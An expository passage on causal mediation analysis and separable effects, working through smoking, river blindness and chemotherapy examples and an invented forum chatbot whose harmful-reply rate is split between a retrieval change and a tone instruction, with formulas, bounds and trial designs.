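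Two standard methods had already flagged both questions. The new analysis adds the attribution to vocabulary, which comes from treating language background and vocabulary score as the same thing. People with low scores may also read more slowly or have less practice with word problems, and the data cannot separate these from vocabulary. Rewriting the questions in simpler words and giving both versions to similar people would be a much better test.

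### Who chooses the variables?

A sceptic could object that no data can justify the choice of components behind each of these splits. Statistical methods apply only once the variables exist, so someone must first decide that a cigarette consists of nicotine and everything else, or that an instruction consists of warmth and deference. Each choice also hides the causes that the investigator did not think of. Robins and colleagues do not deny this, since their formal definition takes the components to be whatever the investigator proposes.

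The sceptic is right that the variables come from a subjective choice, and a more elaborate diagram would not change that. But a claim that rests on a subjective choice can still be false. A trial of real nicotine-free cigarettes could show that the prediction was wrong, whatever reasons the investigators had for singling out nicotine. Robins and colleagues make this point against treating N and O as mere formal constructions. If N and O were only two copies of a spreadsheet column, no trial could test the prediction, because they would not correspond to anything a factory could make.

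If the prediction fails, investigators cannot tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong. One or both no-direct-effect conditions might be false, or the investigators might have missed a common cause of high blood pressure and heart attacks. Robins and colleagues add that some other pair of components might satisfy the conditions even if nicotine and the rest of the cigarette do not. Even a successful prediction would not show that this is the only reasonable way to divide up a cigarette.

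Naming an intervention also helps people disagree productively. Physicians who don't know the mathematics can still discuss whether a nicotine-free cigarette would leave blood pressure unchanged. Similarly, two engineers who disagree about whether "deference" is a real part of an instruction can each write the replacement line they have in mind. If they find that they meant different things by the word, they have two splits to test.

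## Calculating a combination that was never observed

Engineers who agree on a split can test it by building the missing versions. If two conditions hold, they can calculate what those versions would do before building them, using only records from the versions they already have.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about discussions on web forums (the example and all its figures are invented). An update makes two changes. New retrieval software chooses which forum posts to put in the prompt, and a new instruction tells the model to match the tone of the discussion. The company gives the update to a random half of its users, has people check the replies, and records whether each prompt contained a hostile post:

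| | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that contain a hostile post | 10% | 40% |
| Harmful replies when there is no hostile post | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful replies when there is a hostile post | 5% | 30% |

Overall, the old version produces 14 harmful replies per 1,000 (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%), and the updated version produces 132 (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%). About nine in ten of the updated version's harmful replies followed a hostile post, so the retrieval software appears to be the main cause.

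In the notation of the cigarette example, A is the update, N is the retrieval software and O is the tone instruction. Each is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. M is 1 if the prompt contains a hostile post, and Y is 1 if the reply is harmful. Nobody has used the new tone instruction with the old retrieval software (n=0, o=1), or the old tone instruction with the new retrieval software (n=1, o=0).

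### Two conditions and a formula

Proposition 1 of Robins, Richardson and Shpitser gives conditions under which the two existing arms determine a missing one. For the new tone with the old retrieval, they are:

- The mediator's distribution does not depend on O. With the old retrieval, hostile posts appear equally often under either tone instruction: P(M(n=0, o=1) = m) = P(M(n=0, o=0) = m).
- Given the mediator, the outcome does not depend on N. With the new tone, prompts with the same value of M lead to harmful replies equally often under either retrieval software: P(Y(n=0, o=1) = y | M(n=0, o=1) = m) = P(Y(n=1, o=1) = y | M(n=1, o=1) = m).

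These are the no-direct-effect conditions in their weaker form, for a population instead of for every individual. Statisticians also call them "dismissible component" conditions, because each one allows the investigator to drop a component from part of the calculation. The left side of each equation describes the version that nobody has run, and the right side describes one that the company has. The harm rate for the missing version follows in three steps:

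E[Y(n=0, o=1)]

= Σₘ E[Y(n=0, o=1) | M(n=0, o=1) = m] × P(M(n=0, o=1) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(n=1, o=1) | M(n=1, o=1) = m] × P(M(n=0, o=0) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A=1, M=m] × p(m | A=0)

The first step divides the replies by whether the prompt contained a hostile post. The second uses the two conditions to replace each term. The third holds because the company assigned the versions at random, and because N and O both equal A in its records. The last line is the *mediation formula*, which Pearl had derived in a different way.

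Robins and Richardson acknowledge that the result may seem surprising, since calculations of this kind normally need some people who received the combination in question. This one works without them because the mediator's distribution requires only the old retrieval, and the harm rates require only the new tone.

Each of the four arms has three numbers: how often hostile posts appear, the harm rate when one appears, and the harm rate when none does. That makes 12 in all. If the conditions hold for both missing arms, the first number depends only on the retrieval software and the other two depend only on the tone instruction, which leaves six different numbers. The two existing versions supply all six, so no numbers are left over to check the conditions.

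For the new tone with the old retrieval, the formula gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. The other missing arm needs the corresponding pair of conditions, with the values of n and o reversed, and gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. In harmful replies per 1,000:

| | Old retrieval | New retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Old tone | 14 (observed) | 26 (calculated) |
| New tone | 48 (calculated) | 132 (observed) |

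If the company can undo only one change, it should undo the tone instruction, which would leave 26 harmful replies per 1,000. Undoing the retrieval change would leave 48. Most of the harmful replies followed hostile posts, but hostile posts led to far fewer harmful replies under the old tone. The tone instruction alone adds 34 harmful replies per 1,000 and the retrieval change alone adds 12, but together they add 118, so most of the increase requires both changes.

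With 1,000 checked replies for each version, the estimate of 48 could vary by chance from about 36 to 60. This range assumes that the conditions hold. According to *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in a continuous-time illness-death model*, the four-arm trial is unnecessary if the components exist and the assumptions hold.

### How the conditions can fail

An engineer can partly check the first condition by reading the code. If the software chooses the posts before the model receives the tone instruction, the instruction cannot affect which posts are used for that reply. But some chatbots let the model retrieve more posts, and a model told to match the tone of a discussion might do so more often. If hostile posts then appeared in 20% of prompts instead of 10%, the new tone with the old retrieval would produce 76 harmful replies per 1,000, not 48.

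The second condition can fail because the label "hostile" covers posts of differing severity. The new software may find nastier posts than the old software did, and both kinds would fall in the same row of the records. If the hostile posts found by the old software led to harmful replies 15% of the time under the new tone, instead of 30%, the true rate would be 33 per 1,000.

The company could avoid this problem by recording all the text the software retrieved. If the retrieval change affects nothing except that text, the second condition holds by construction, an advantage medical researchers seldom have. However, the formula also requires every mediator value that occurs with the old retrieval to occur in the updated version. Two versions that choose different posts may hardly ever retrieve the same text, and the formula would then lack the necessary harm rates. A useful mediator has to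 be detailed enough to capture how retrieval causes harm and coarse enough that both versions produce the same values.

The same requirement arises in medicine. Deng, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint*, study vaccine trials in which the mediator is an immune response, such as antibody level. They assume that the immune responses of vaccinated and unvaccinated people overlap. If every vaccinated person had antibodies and nobody on placebo did, the trial could not show how often vaccinated people without antibodies fall ill.

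### A hidden common cause

Threads on heated topics attract more hostile posts, and the chatbot may also reply more harmfully on those topics whatever the posts say. In that case, the topic is a common cause of M and Y. Randomly assigning the versions does not solve this, just as it did not for blood pressure in the smoking trial.

The error can be large. Suppose 40% of threads are about heated topics, and the new software finds a hostile post for every one of those threads and for no others. Suppose also that, under the new tone, the chatbot writes harmful replies in 30% of heated threads and 2% of the rest, whether or not the prompt contains a hostile post. The updated version's records would then match the first table exactly. The formula predicts that the new tone with the old retrieval software would produce 48 harmful replies per 1,000. It would actually produce 132, the same as the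 full update, so restoring the old retrieval software would not reduce harmful replies.

If the company records the topic, C, it can do the calculation within each topic and then average:

E[Y(n=0, o=1)] = Σ E[Y | A=1, M=m, C=c] × p(m | A=0, C=c) × p(c)

where the sum runs over all values of m and c. This works for a common cause that the update does not affect, provided that no others are missing. Even with the topic recorded, the company could not use the formula in the extreme case above, because the updated version has no heated threads without a hostile post. It would at least find out that its records cannot answer the question.

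Investigators rarely know that they have recorded every common cause. Deng and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis to examine how much unmeasured common causes of the different disease events could change the results. Robins and Richardson describe a scenario in which the ordinary diagram of the smoking trial is correct, but hidden confounding still invalidates the prediction for the nicotine-free cigarette.

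### Three rival graphs

A common cause that the treatment itself changes creates a different problem, even when the investigator has measured it. Body weight had this role in the cigarette example. In the chatbot, it might be whether the system runs a second search before it replies. A second search brings in more posts, one of which may be hostile. It also makes the prompt longer, which may weaken the model's attention to its safety rules. Call this variable L. A finer breakdown of the company's records, which agrees with the totals in the first table, might look like this:

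| | No second search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies, old version | 80% | 20% |
| Share of replies, updated version | 40% | 60% |
| Prompts with a hostile post, old version | 5% | 30% |
| Prompts with a hostile post, updated version | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful replies without a hostile post, updated version | 1% | 3.5% |
| Harmful replies with a hostile post, updated version | 12% | 32% |

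The update made second searches three times as common, but the records do not show which component was responsible. The new software might search again when its first results are poor, the new tone instruction might lead the model to request more of the discussion, or both might be true. As with body weight, each possibility gives a different expanded graph.

To predict the harm rate for the new tone with the old retrieval, the company can first work within each column. Without a second search, the rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%. With one, it would be 0.70 × 3.5% + 0.30 × 32% = 12.05%. The overall rate then depends on how often this version would search twice:

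- If only the retrieval software affects L, the old share of 20% applies, and the rate is 36.5 per 1,000. The formula is Σ E[Y | A=1, m, l] × p(m | A=0, l) × p(l | A=0).
- If only the tone instruction affects L, the new share of 60% applies, and the rate is 78.5 per 1,000. The last term of the formula becomes p(l | A=1).
- If both affect L, the formula needs the share of second searches under the old retrieval and the new tone. Nobody has seen that combination, so the rate could be anywhere from 15.5 to 120.5 per 1,000.

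The earlier answer of 48 is wrong under the first two graphs and could be right under the third only by coincidence. When only retrieval affects L, retrieval can affect harm without going through hostile posts. When only the tone instruction affects L, that instruction changes how often hostile posts appear.

Under the general rule in Proposition 2 of Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, the existing data determine a missing arm if there are no hidden common causes and no variable receives arrows from two components with different settings. This condition comes from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005). A variable that does receive such arrows is called a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story, because the calculation would need L to respond as if the update had happened along one route and had not happened along another.

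*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses the term "recanting witness" more broadly, for any variable that the treatment affects and that confounds the mediator and the outcome. By that definition, the second search is a recanting witness in all three graphs, but in the interventionist approach it blocks the calculation only in the third.

The company could solve the problem in the third graph without judging any more replies. It would only have to run the new tone with the old retrieval and count how many prompts lead to a second search. About 400 prompts would be enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, which would reduce the uncertainty from this source to about 5 harmful replies per 1,000.

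Investigators who have recorded neither L nor its causes are in a worse position. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses proxies for an unrecorded witness, which are other measurements related to it. It estimates the effect that runs from the treatment to the mediator and on to the outcome, with the witness kept at its untreated value. This estimate answers a narrower question than what would happen if the company restored its old retrieval software.

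#### Where does the tar go?

Dividing a component further can show which graph belongs to which product. In the division into tar, nicotine and everything else, Robins and Richardson suppose that only tar directly changes L (here body weight) and only nicotine directly changes blood pressure.

A cigarette without nicotine still contains tar, so its smokers would have the weight of ordinary smokers. This fits the second graph, in which tar belongs to "everything else". The first graph, in which L depends only on N, instead fits a cigarette without nicotine or tar, whose smokers would have the weight of quitters. Both formulas are then correct, but they predict heart attacks for different cigarettes.

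If nicotine also changes body weight, this division cannot be used to predict the effect of a cigarette with tar but no nicotine, because nobody in the old trial had that combination. Similarly, the chatbot company could treat a setting that controls second searches as a third component, but it would need to know that no other part of the update affected those searches.

Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, object that choosing one of these graphs changes the original question. Someone who asks how much of smoking's harm goes through blood pressure presumably wants to include the route from smoking to weight to blood pressure. The effect of the nicotine component omits this route under the second graph and includes it under the first, but the first also adds the harm that weight does to the heart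 without changing blood pressure.

The objection is reasonable if the goal is to measure how important blood pressure is. It is much weaker for a manufacturer who wants to know what a particular cigarette would do, or for an engineer choosing which change to undo.

Chen and Lin illustrate the three-way division with prenatal care, which can reduce smoking during pregnancy. Smoking affects preterm birth and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. They divide adequate care into three components: help with smoking and general health education, assessment and prevention of pre-eclampsia, and everything else. They reinterpret estimates from an earlier study, since the formulas are the same. The first component lowers the odds of preterm birth by 0.7% and the third by 54.3%, while the second has no significant effect.

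These labels depend on the assumption that each part of the care acts only on its own variable. Health education, for example, could easily affect more than smoking. Chen and Lin also suggest that the care in the dataset may not have included low-dose aspirin, which reduces pre-eclampsia in women at high risk. If so, the estimate for the second component is a poor guide to what better prevention could achieve.

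### Treatments that continue over time

A tone instruction acts throughout a conversation. If the chatbot's first reply is rude, the user may answer angrily, and the software may then retrieve more hostile posts. The tone has then affected the mediator, so the formula for a single reply does not apply to the whole conversation.

González-Pérez, Wanis and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding and Inference on Separable Effects for Sustained Treatments*, extend the method to medical treatments that patients take repeatedly, where the conditions apply at each point in time, given what has happened so far. They record only which treatment a patient started and whether the patient is still following it, because tracking every component at every point would make the diagrams very large. They suggest that similar arguments would justify mediation analysis over time more generally.

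They tried the method on a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment, using the records of 2,586 patients over the age of 75. As in the earlier work by Stensrud and colleagues, one component acts on receptors in the kidneys and the other is the rest of the treatment. They estimated the risk of acute kidney injury within 30 months if everyone had kept to their treatment (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

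| Treatment | Risk of kidney injury |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10% (6 to 16) |
| Intensive | 21% (10 to 36) |
| Kidney component only | 21% (5 to 41) |
| Intensive without the kidney component | 31% (5 to 61) |

Nobody in the trial received either of the last two treatments, and the estimates for them are much less certain than the others. González-Pérez and colleagues found no clear evidence that removing the kidney component would change the risk. A trial that randomly assigned all four treatments, with perfect adherence and no patients lost to follow-up, could test whether it does without relying on the no-direct-effect conditions.

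## Choosing between separable effects and other measures of mediation

The calculation for the forum chatbot concerned a version of the software that combines the new tone instruction with the old retrieval. Many statisticians would instead ask how much of the update's harm came through hostile posts. They compare the old and new versions while the mediator, hostile posts, "stays the same", which can mean at least three things.

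### Three ways to hold a mediator still

A *controlled direct effect* gives everyone the same value of the mediator:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

Here Y(a, m) is the outcome when someone sets the treatment to a and the mediator to m. The company could add a hostile post to every prompt, or strip hostile posts from all of them, and compare harm with and without the update. If no hidden factor influences both hostile posts and harm, it can estimate the results from its existing records. The update adds 250 harmful replies per 1,000 when every prompt contains a hostile post (30% against 5%) and 10 when none does (2% against 1%). The second figure is useful to a company that plans to filter out hostile posts. Neither figure measures how much of the actual increase of 118 came through hostile posts, because only some prompts in real traffic contain one.

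In medicine, a controlled effect may depend on a scenario that nobody could create. In the prostate cancer trial, it would be the effect of DES on cancer deaths if nobody could die of other causes. *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics* calls this kind of scenario "generally impossible".

The *natural direct effect* lets the mediator differ from one prompt to the next, but keeps each at the value it would have had without the treatment. The *natural indirect effect* is the rest of the total:

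NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

M(0) records whether a prompt would have contained a hostile post under the old version. If the mediation formula is right, the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 48 per 1,000, so the direct effect is 34 and the indirect effect is 84.

*Randomised interventional effects* replace each prompt's own M(0) with a random draw from the distribution of M(0), usually among prompts with the same recorded background. In effect, the company would put a hostile post into a randomly chosen 10% of prompts.

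| Measure | How much harm does the update add if... | Direct effect per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | every prompt contains a hostile post, or none does? | 250 or 10 |
| Natural | hostile posts appear in the same prompts as under the old version? | 34 |
| Interventional | a lottery places hostile posts at the old version's rate? | 34 |
| Separable | the company adopts only the new tone instruction? | 34 |

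The last three figures agree because they all come from the mediation formula, but each measure needs different assumptions. According to Chen and Lin, the interventional effects need the weakest assumptions.

However, the lottery can produce an indirect effect even when the change of retrieval software causes no harm. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, which the company has not told apart. For the first kind, the new software always finds a hostile post and the old software never did, but the model replies harmlessly anyway. For the second kind, a hostile post would always lead to a harmful reply, but neither the old nor the new software ever finds one. The change of software therefore causes no harm. But it raises the share of prompts with hostile posts from 0 to 50%, and a lottery at that rate would put hostile posts into half of the second kind, which is a quarter of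 all prompts. The interventional indirect effect would be 250 harmful replies per 1,000 prompts.

Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, cite a case in which all the individual effects have the same sign but the interventional effect has the opposite sign. They also warn that interventional effects may not add up to the total effect.

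### Pearl's case for natural effects

In Pearl's models, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it. For the chatbot:

M = f_M(A, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

Each prompt has its own error terms, and they are the same whichever version handles it. Therefore

Y(1, M(0)) = f_Y(1, f_M(0, ε_M), ε_Y)

has a definite value for every prompt, even if nobody could bring about the situation it describes. Many statisticians accept the principle "no causation without manipulation". Pearl's answer, which Chen and Lin quote, was "Causation without manipulation? You bet!"

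Pearl's example from employment law shows the appeal of this view. A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex, religion or national origin "and everything else had been the same". If M stands for the employee's qualifications, the court was asking about a natural direct effect, and it could do so without first dividing race into components.

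The court's question is also about the past. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) sorts causal quantities by the information they require. A total effect compares two averages, both of which a randomised trial can estimate. Natural effects combine the results of interventions that cannot be carried out together, so randomising the treatment is not enough to determine them. Wu and Wang consider such quantities useful when a question is intrinsically about attribution, but not necessarily when averages are enough for a decision.

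To calculate natural effects, Pearl assumes that the error terms are independent of each other. The mediation formula then follows.

### What an experiment on A and M cannot check

Robins and Richardson object to this last assumption. The formula uses the harm rate among prompts that contain a hostile post under the updated version. But Y(1, M(0)) requires the rate for prompts that would have contained one under the old version. Pearl's assumption makes these rates equal because it implies *cross-world independence*:

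Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), for every m

The cross-world independence assumption is named for the two worlds it involves, one with the update and one without it. To check it in patients, an investigator would have to leave a person untreated, record the mediator, restore the person to their original state, and then treat them with the mediator set to its recorded value. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, note that such a trial is rarely possible. The problem is different inside a network, which a developer can run twice on the same input.

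Investigators can test a weaker condition, that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a) within a single world. They randomize both A and M, which gives four groups, and compare each group with the people in the old data who happened to have the same values. A difference would reveal a hidden common cause of M and Y.

Some researchers have argued that it is hard to think of a realistic case that satisfies the weaker condition but not cross-world independence. Robins and colleagues offer the ivermectin trial as such a case.

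### The river blindness example

Here A is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for people outside it, who can buy ivermectin in shops but have no clinic. M is whether a person takes ivermectin, and Y is whether they have poor vision nine months later. Ivermectin kills larvae in the eye, and in some patients the immune system overreacts and damages their sight. The trial's clinic treats this reaction with drugs that suppress the immune system. A fire later destroys the clinic's treatment records, so the investigators have only A, M and Y.

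People also differ in how readily they accept treatment, and nobody has recorded this. Outside the trial there is no clinic, so willingness can affect vision only by affecting who buys ivermectin. In the trial, a coin toss decides who takes ivermectin, so willingness affects only who uses the clinic. It is therefore not a common cause of M and Y in either setting.

Suppose half the people are willing and half are reluctant (all the figures are invented). Outside the trial, 80% of willing people and 20% of reluctant people take ivermectin, or 50% overall. The rates of poor vision are:

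| | No ivermectin | Ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the trial | 40% | 36% |
| In the trial, willing people | 40% | 10% |
| In the trial, reluctant people | 40% | 30% |
| In the trial, everyone | 40% | 20% |

The investigators see only the first and last rows. They want to know what share of people would have poor vision if they had a clinic but still chose for themselves whether to take ivermectin. This is the average of Y(1, M(0)), and the mediation formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%.

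The true figure is lower because the people who choose ivermectin are mostly those who would also use the clinic. Of those who choose it, 80% are willing to use the clinic, so their rate of poor vision would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The overall rate would be 27%, compared with 38% without a clinic, so the clinic would prevent 11 cases per 100 people, while the formula predicts 8.

Suppose the investigators run an experiment that randomly sets A and M. Outside the trial, they find poor vision in 40% of people assigned no ivermectin and 36% of people assigned ivermectin. In the trial, the rates are 40% and 20%. All four rates match the old data, so the investigators see no sign of a hidden common cause and have no reason to doubt the 30%.

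An experiment that provided the clinic separately would reveal the mistake. If a charity opened a clinic for people outside the trial, and they decided whether to take ivermectin before hearing about the clinic, 27% of them would have poor vision. Among those who chose ivermectin, the rate would be 14%, not the 20% seen in the trial.

The formula is just as wrong for the separable effect, which treats the clinic as a component. But treating the clinic this way lets the investigators see which experiment to run. The formula is correct for the reverse combination, a trial without a clinic, because willingness would then affect neither who takes ivermectin nor who gets further treatment.

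Andrews and Didelez describe a similar problem with knee replacement, where the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that damages the knee joint and also worsens scarring after surgery. Without surgery, the gene slows people's walking. With an artificial knee, the gene no longer slows their walking, but the scars reduce their quality of life.

They then simulated 327,680 versions of this example for each of two kinds of outcome. When quality of life could only be high or low, the formula's error was at most about 4 percentage points, but the relative error reached almost 70%.

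### Bounds for the chatbot

The chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose the old retrieval software finds more hostile posts on heated topics, while the new software finds them equally often on every topic. Suppose also that, for a given kind of post, heated topics lead to more harmful replies only under the new tone. No experiment on A and M would detect that the topic affects hostile posts in one version and harm in the other.

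When M and Y each have two values, Robins and Richardson's bounds show how much this could matter. They assume that such an experiment would find no hidden common cause, but they allow any violation of cross-world independence. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is at least

max{0, P(M=0 | A=0) + P(Y=1 | A=1, M=0) − 1} + max{0, P(M=1 | A=0) + P(Y=1 | A=1, M=1) − 1}

and at most

min{P(M=0 | A=0), P(Y=1 | A=1, M=0)} + min{P(M=1 | A=0), P(Y=1 | A=1, M=1)}

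(Robins and colleagues write a for the new value of the treatment and a′ for the old one in these bounds, but the other way round when they define the effect.)

For the chatbot, both terms of the lower bound are zero, since 0.9 + 0.02 and 0.1 + 0.3 are both less than 1. The upper bound is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. The formula gives 48 harmful replies per 1,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 120. Subtracting the old version's 14 gives a natural direct effect between −14 and 106, so the effect could be to reduce harmful replies or to increase them.

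The upper limit applies if the old software retrieves hostile posts only for prompts where such a post would lead to a harmful reply under the new tone. This is possible because about 30% of prompts are of this kind, and only 10% contain a hostile post under the old retrieval. The lower limit applies if the old software retrieves hostile posts only for prompts where they would not lead to a harmful reply, including the few prompts that would have led to a harmful reply without a hostile post.

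Unlike a confidence interval, these limits would not narrow with more replies. Both limits are possible in this example, but *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bounds are not always as tight as they could be, although Robins and colleagues describe them as sharp.

If the company cannot rule out an ordinary hidden common cause either, the range widens to 0 to 512 per 1,000. Breum and colleagues prove that the tightest bounds in this situation are the same for natural and separable effects. Splitting the update into components does not by itself add information about a combination that nobody has run.

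### When natural and separable effects agree

The two effects are the same if the no-direct-effect conditions hold for every prompt, and not only on average. Retrieval alone then decides whether a prompt contains a hostile post, so M(a=0) = M(n=0). Once the posts are in the prompt, only the tone instruction matters, so Y(a=1, m) = Y(o=1, m). Together these give

Y(a=1, M(a=0)) = Y(n=0, o=1)

The left side involves two worlds, but the right side describes a chatbot that the company can build. The derivation holds when there are hidden common causes, so running the missing version would measure the natural effect even when the mediation formula gives the wrong answer, as opening the clinic does in the river blindness example.

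The effects can differ when the update changes a common cause of M and Y, such as the second search, L. The natural effect then depends on

Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0)))

Here the second search, L, has to respond to the update where it affects the reply directly, but not where it affects the retrieved posts. No combination of retrieval software and tone instruction does this. If only the retrieval software affects L, the missing version gives Y(1, L(0), M(0, L(0))). If only the tone instruction affects L, the missing version gives Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1))). If both affect L, the company can still build the missing version and count the harmful replies, but that version matches no quantity defined by setting the whole update on or off.

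### Does a separable effect have to measure mediation?

Chen and Lin judge each measure by a criterion from Miles. An indirect effect should be zero if, for every individual, either the treatment does not change the mediator or the mediator does not change the outcome. The natural indirect effect always meets this criterion, but the interventional indirect effect can violate it, as it did with the two kinds of prompt.

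The separable indirect effect can also fail if the no-direct-effect conditions hold only on average. For example, the two parts of the update might cancel out on exactly the prompts where hostile posts matter. The full update would leave these prompts' posts unchanged, but undoing the retrieval change alone would alter them. Opposite effects on other prompts could hide this in the averages. To rule this out, the conditions must hold for every individual. Chen and Lin point out that this assumption is stronger than Pearl's and no easier to test.

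Their objection about changing the question also applies when there is a variable like the second search, and they conclude that separable effects then no longer measure mediation. They show that an investigator can still calculate natural effects in that case if the treatment and the mediator do not interact. For the chatbot, this would require the update to add the same amount of harm with and without a hostile post, but in the records it adds 25 times as much with one.

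Lai and colleagues are more hopeful about cross-world independence. They attribute its violations to omitted mediators and argue that including enough mediators can make the assumption approximately true, much as adjusting for enough confounders makes two groups comparable.

This would not have solved the problem in the river blindness study. Even if the clinic's records had survived and the investigators had added its treatment as a second mediator, they would not know how often people who choose ivermectin for themselves would use a clinic. They would have to measure willingness to use one, or open the clinic and observe how often those people use it.

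Robins and colleagues had already answered such criticisms before Chen and Lin made them. They regard their theory as complete without natural effects, which they compare to a ladder that can be kicked away once climbed. If nicotine-free cigarettes are about to go on sale, the number of heart attacks they would cause matters to public health whether or not it equals a natural effect. Chen and Lin accept that separable effects remain valuable in practice because they are intuitive and testable.

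Lai and colleagues give the example of a cancer treatment, an antibody with three parts that bind to different targets. One part blocks a growth signal called EGFR. The natural effect is the difference in cancer-cell killing due to the antibody's influence on this signal. The interventional effect compares results when the signals inside the cells are set at random. The separable effect is the effect of the EGFR-blocking part, which is probably what a manufacturer would want to know when deciding whether to include that part.

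The reply is convincing for an engineer too. When the two parts of an update cancel out, the separable effect fails Miles's criterion because undoing one part would change the harm, which an engineer deciding what to undo needs to know. The reply is much less convincing when nobody can change one component alone, as with the employee's race in the discrimination case. A court still has to decide that case, so it must either adopt an assumption like Pearl's or accept only bounds on the effect.

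## Running the missing combinations and dividing responsibility

The company with the forum chatbot can build both of its missing versions, whereas a court cannot change an employee's race. The company can then randomly assign a quarter of its users to each of the four combinations of retrieval software and tone instruction, and compare the results with the calculated rates of 48 and 26 harmful replies per 1,000.

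The company should also rerun the two versions it has already compared, because users may have started asking about different things since then. If those versions again produce about 14 and 132 harmful replies per 1,000, a surprising result from the other two is unlikely to be due to a change in what users ask. If the company only wants to know about single replies, it can avoid exposing users to harmful ones by sending saved requests through all four versions offline.

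### Finding the condition that failed

Suppose people check 1,000 replies from the version with the new tone and the old retrieval, and find 80 harmful ones instead of the predicted 48. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000), or about 9 per 1,000. The prediction also came from a sample and has a standard error of about 6, so the standard error of the difference is about 11. The gap of 32 is about three times as large, which chance alone would produce less than once in 300 comparisons, so at least one of the conditions behind the formula is almost certainly false.

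To find out which, the company can check each condition separately. If the tone instruction does not affect how often hostile posts appear, about 100 of the 1,000 prompts should contain one. If the retrieval software makes no further difference to harm, about 30% of the replies to those prompts should be harmful, and 2% of the rest. The total could reach 80 in either of these ways:

| In 1,000 replies | Predicted | Tone instruction brings in more hostile posts | Old software's hostile posts do more harm |
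|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a hostile post | 100 | 214 | 100 |
| Harmful replies after a hostile post | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Other harmful replies | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| All harmful replies | 48 | 80 | 80 |

The third column fits the earlier case of a model that requests more of the discussion. Either nastier posts or a hidden common cause, such as the topic, could produce the last column. Robins and colleagues warn of the same ambiguity about body weight in the cigarette example. If the results of a four-arm trial fit neither formula, both components may affect weight, or one of the simpler graphs may be right except for an unmeasured common cause. The company could compare replies within each topic, and if the discrepancy disappears, the topic is probably the reason.

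Checking the conditions separately can also reveal failures that are hard to detect from the total. In the earlier example of milder posts, the total was 33 per 1,000 instead of 48, a gap of less than two standard errors with 1,000 replies in each arm, but the rates after a hostile post, 15% and 30%, would differ by about three and a half standard errors. Two failures can also cancel out. If hostile posts appeared in 20% of prompts and led to harm 16% of the time, the total would still be 48 per 1,000.

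Even a four-arm trial tests the conditions only on average, so it would miss opposite effects that cancel out across prompts. A software company can look for such effects by running the same request with each tone instruction, whereas a doctor usually cannot make the equivalent comparison in a single patient.

The check on the mediator also helps when comparing outcomes within a subgroup. In *Conditional separable effects*, Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) consider a chemotherapy trial that measures quality of life, which is defined only for patients who survive. Suppose one component of the drug attacks the cancer, while another causes diarrhoea and mouth ulcers but does not affect survival. The same patients would then survive with or without the second component, so researchers could fairly compare the survivors' quality of life. A four-arm trial could refute the assumption by showing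 that the second component changed survival. Similarly, if the tone instruction does not affect which prompts contain hostile posts, the company can compare harm after hostile posts under the two tones on the same kinds of prompt.

### Do the components add up to the update?

The four arms show what the two changes do, but the update may have contained something else. To check this, Stensrud and colleagues describe a trial with six arms: the four combinations of components, plus the original treatment and its alternative. Setting both components to 1 should give the same results as the original treatment, and setting both to 0 the same results as the alternative.

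Suppose engineers rebuild the update by adding the new retrieval software and the new tone instruction to the old version. The rebuilt chatbot produces 100 harmful replies per 1,000, while the update that users received still produces 132. Something else in the update, such as a higher temperature setting, must account for the other 32. If the engineers had tested only the four rebuilt versions, they would have explained an increase of 86 per 1,000 and missed this further increase.

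The extra arms are most valuable when the components are not physical parts of the original. Stensrud and colleagues imagine a chemotherapy drug that causes nausea by binding to receptors in the brain, and a modified molecule that doesn't bind to them but still kills cancer cells. The new molecule was never an ingredient of the old drug, so researchers need evidence that it attacks the cancer in the same way. If a company can switch each of the two changes on and off within the update itself, four arms are enough, provided that switching both off restores the old version.

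### Dividing an increase that needs both changes

Suppose the trial confirms all the calculated rates. The engineers now know what every version does, but they can still disagree about which change "drove" the increase of 118 harmful replies per 1,000. The tone instruction alone adds 34 and the retrieval software alone adds 12. The remaining 72 is the *interaction*:

132 − 48 − 26 + 14 = 72

Together, the new retrieval software and the new tone raise the rate of harmful replies by 7.2 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. The new software raises the share of prompts with a hostile post by 30 points. A hostile post raises the chance of a harmful reply by 4 points under the old tone and by 28 under the new one, a difference of 24 points. The excess is therefore 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072.

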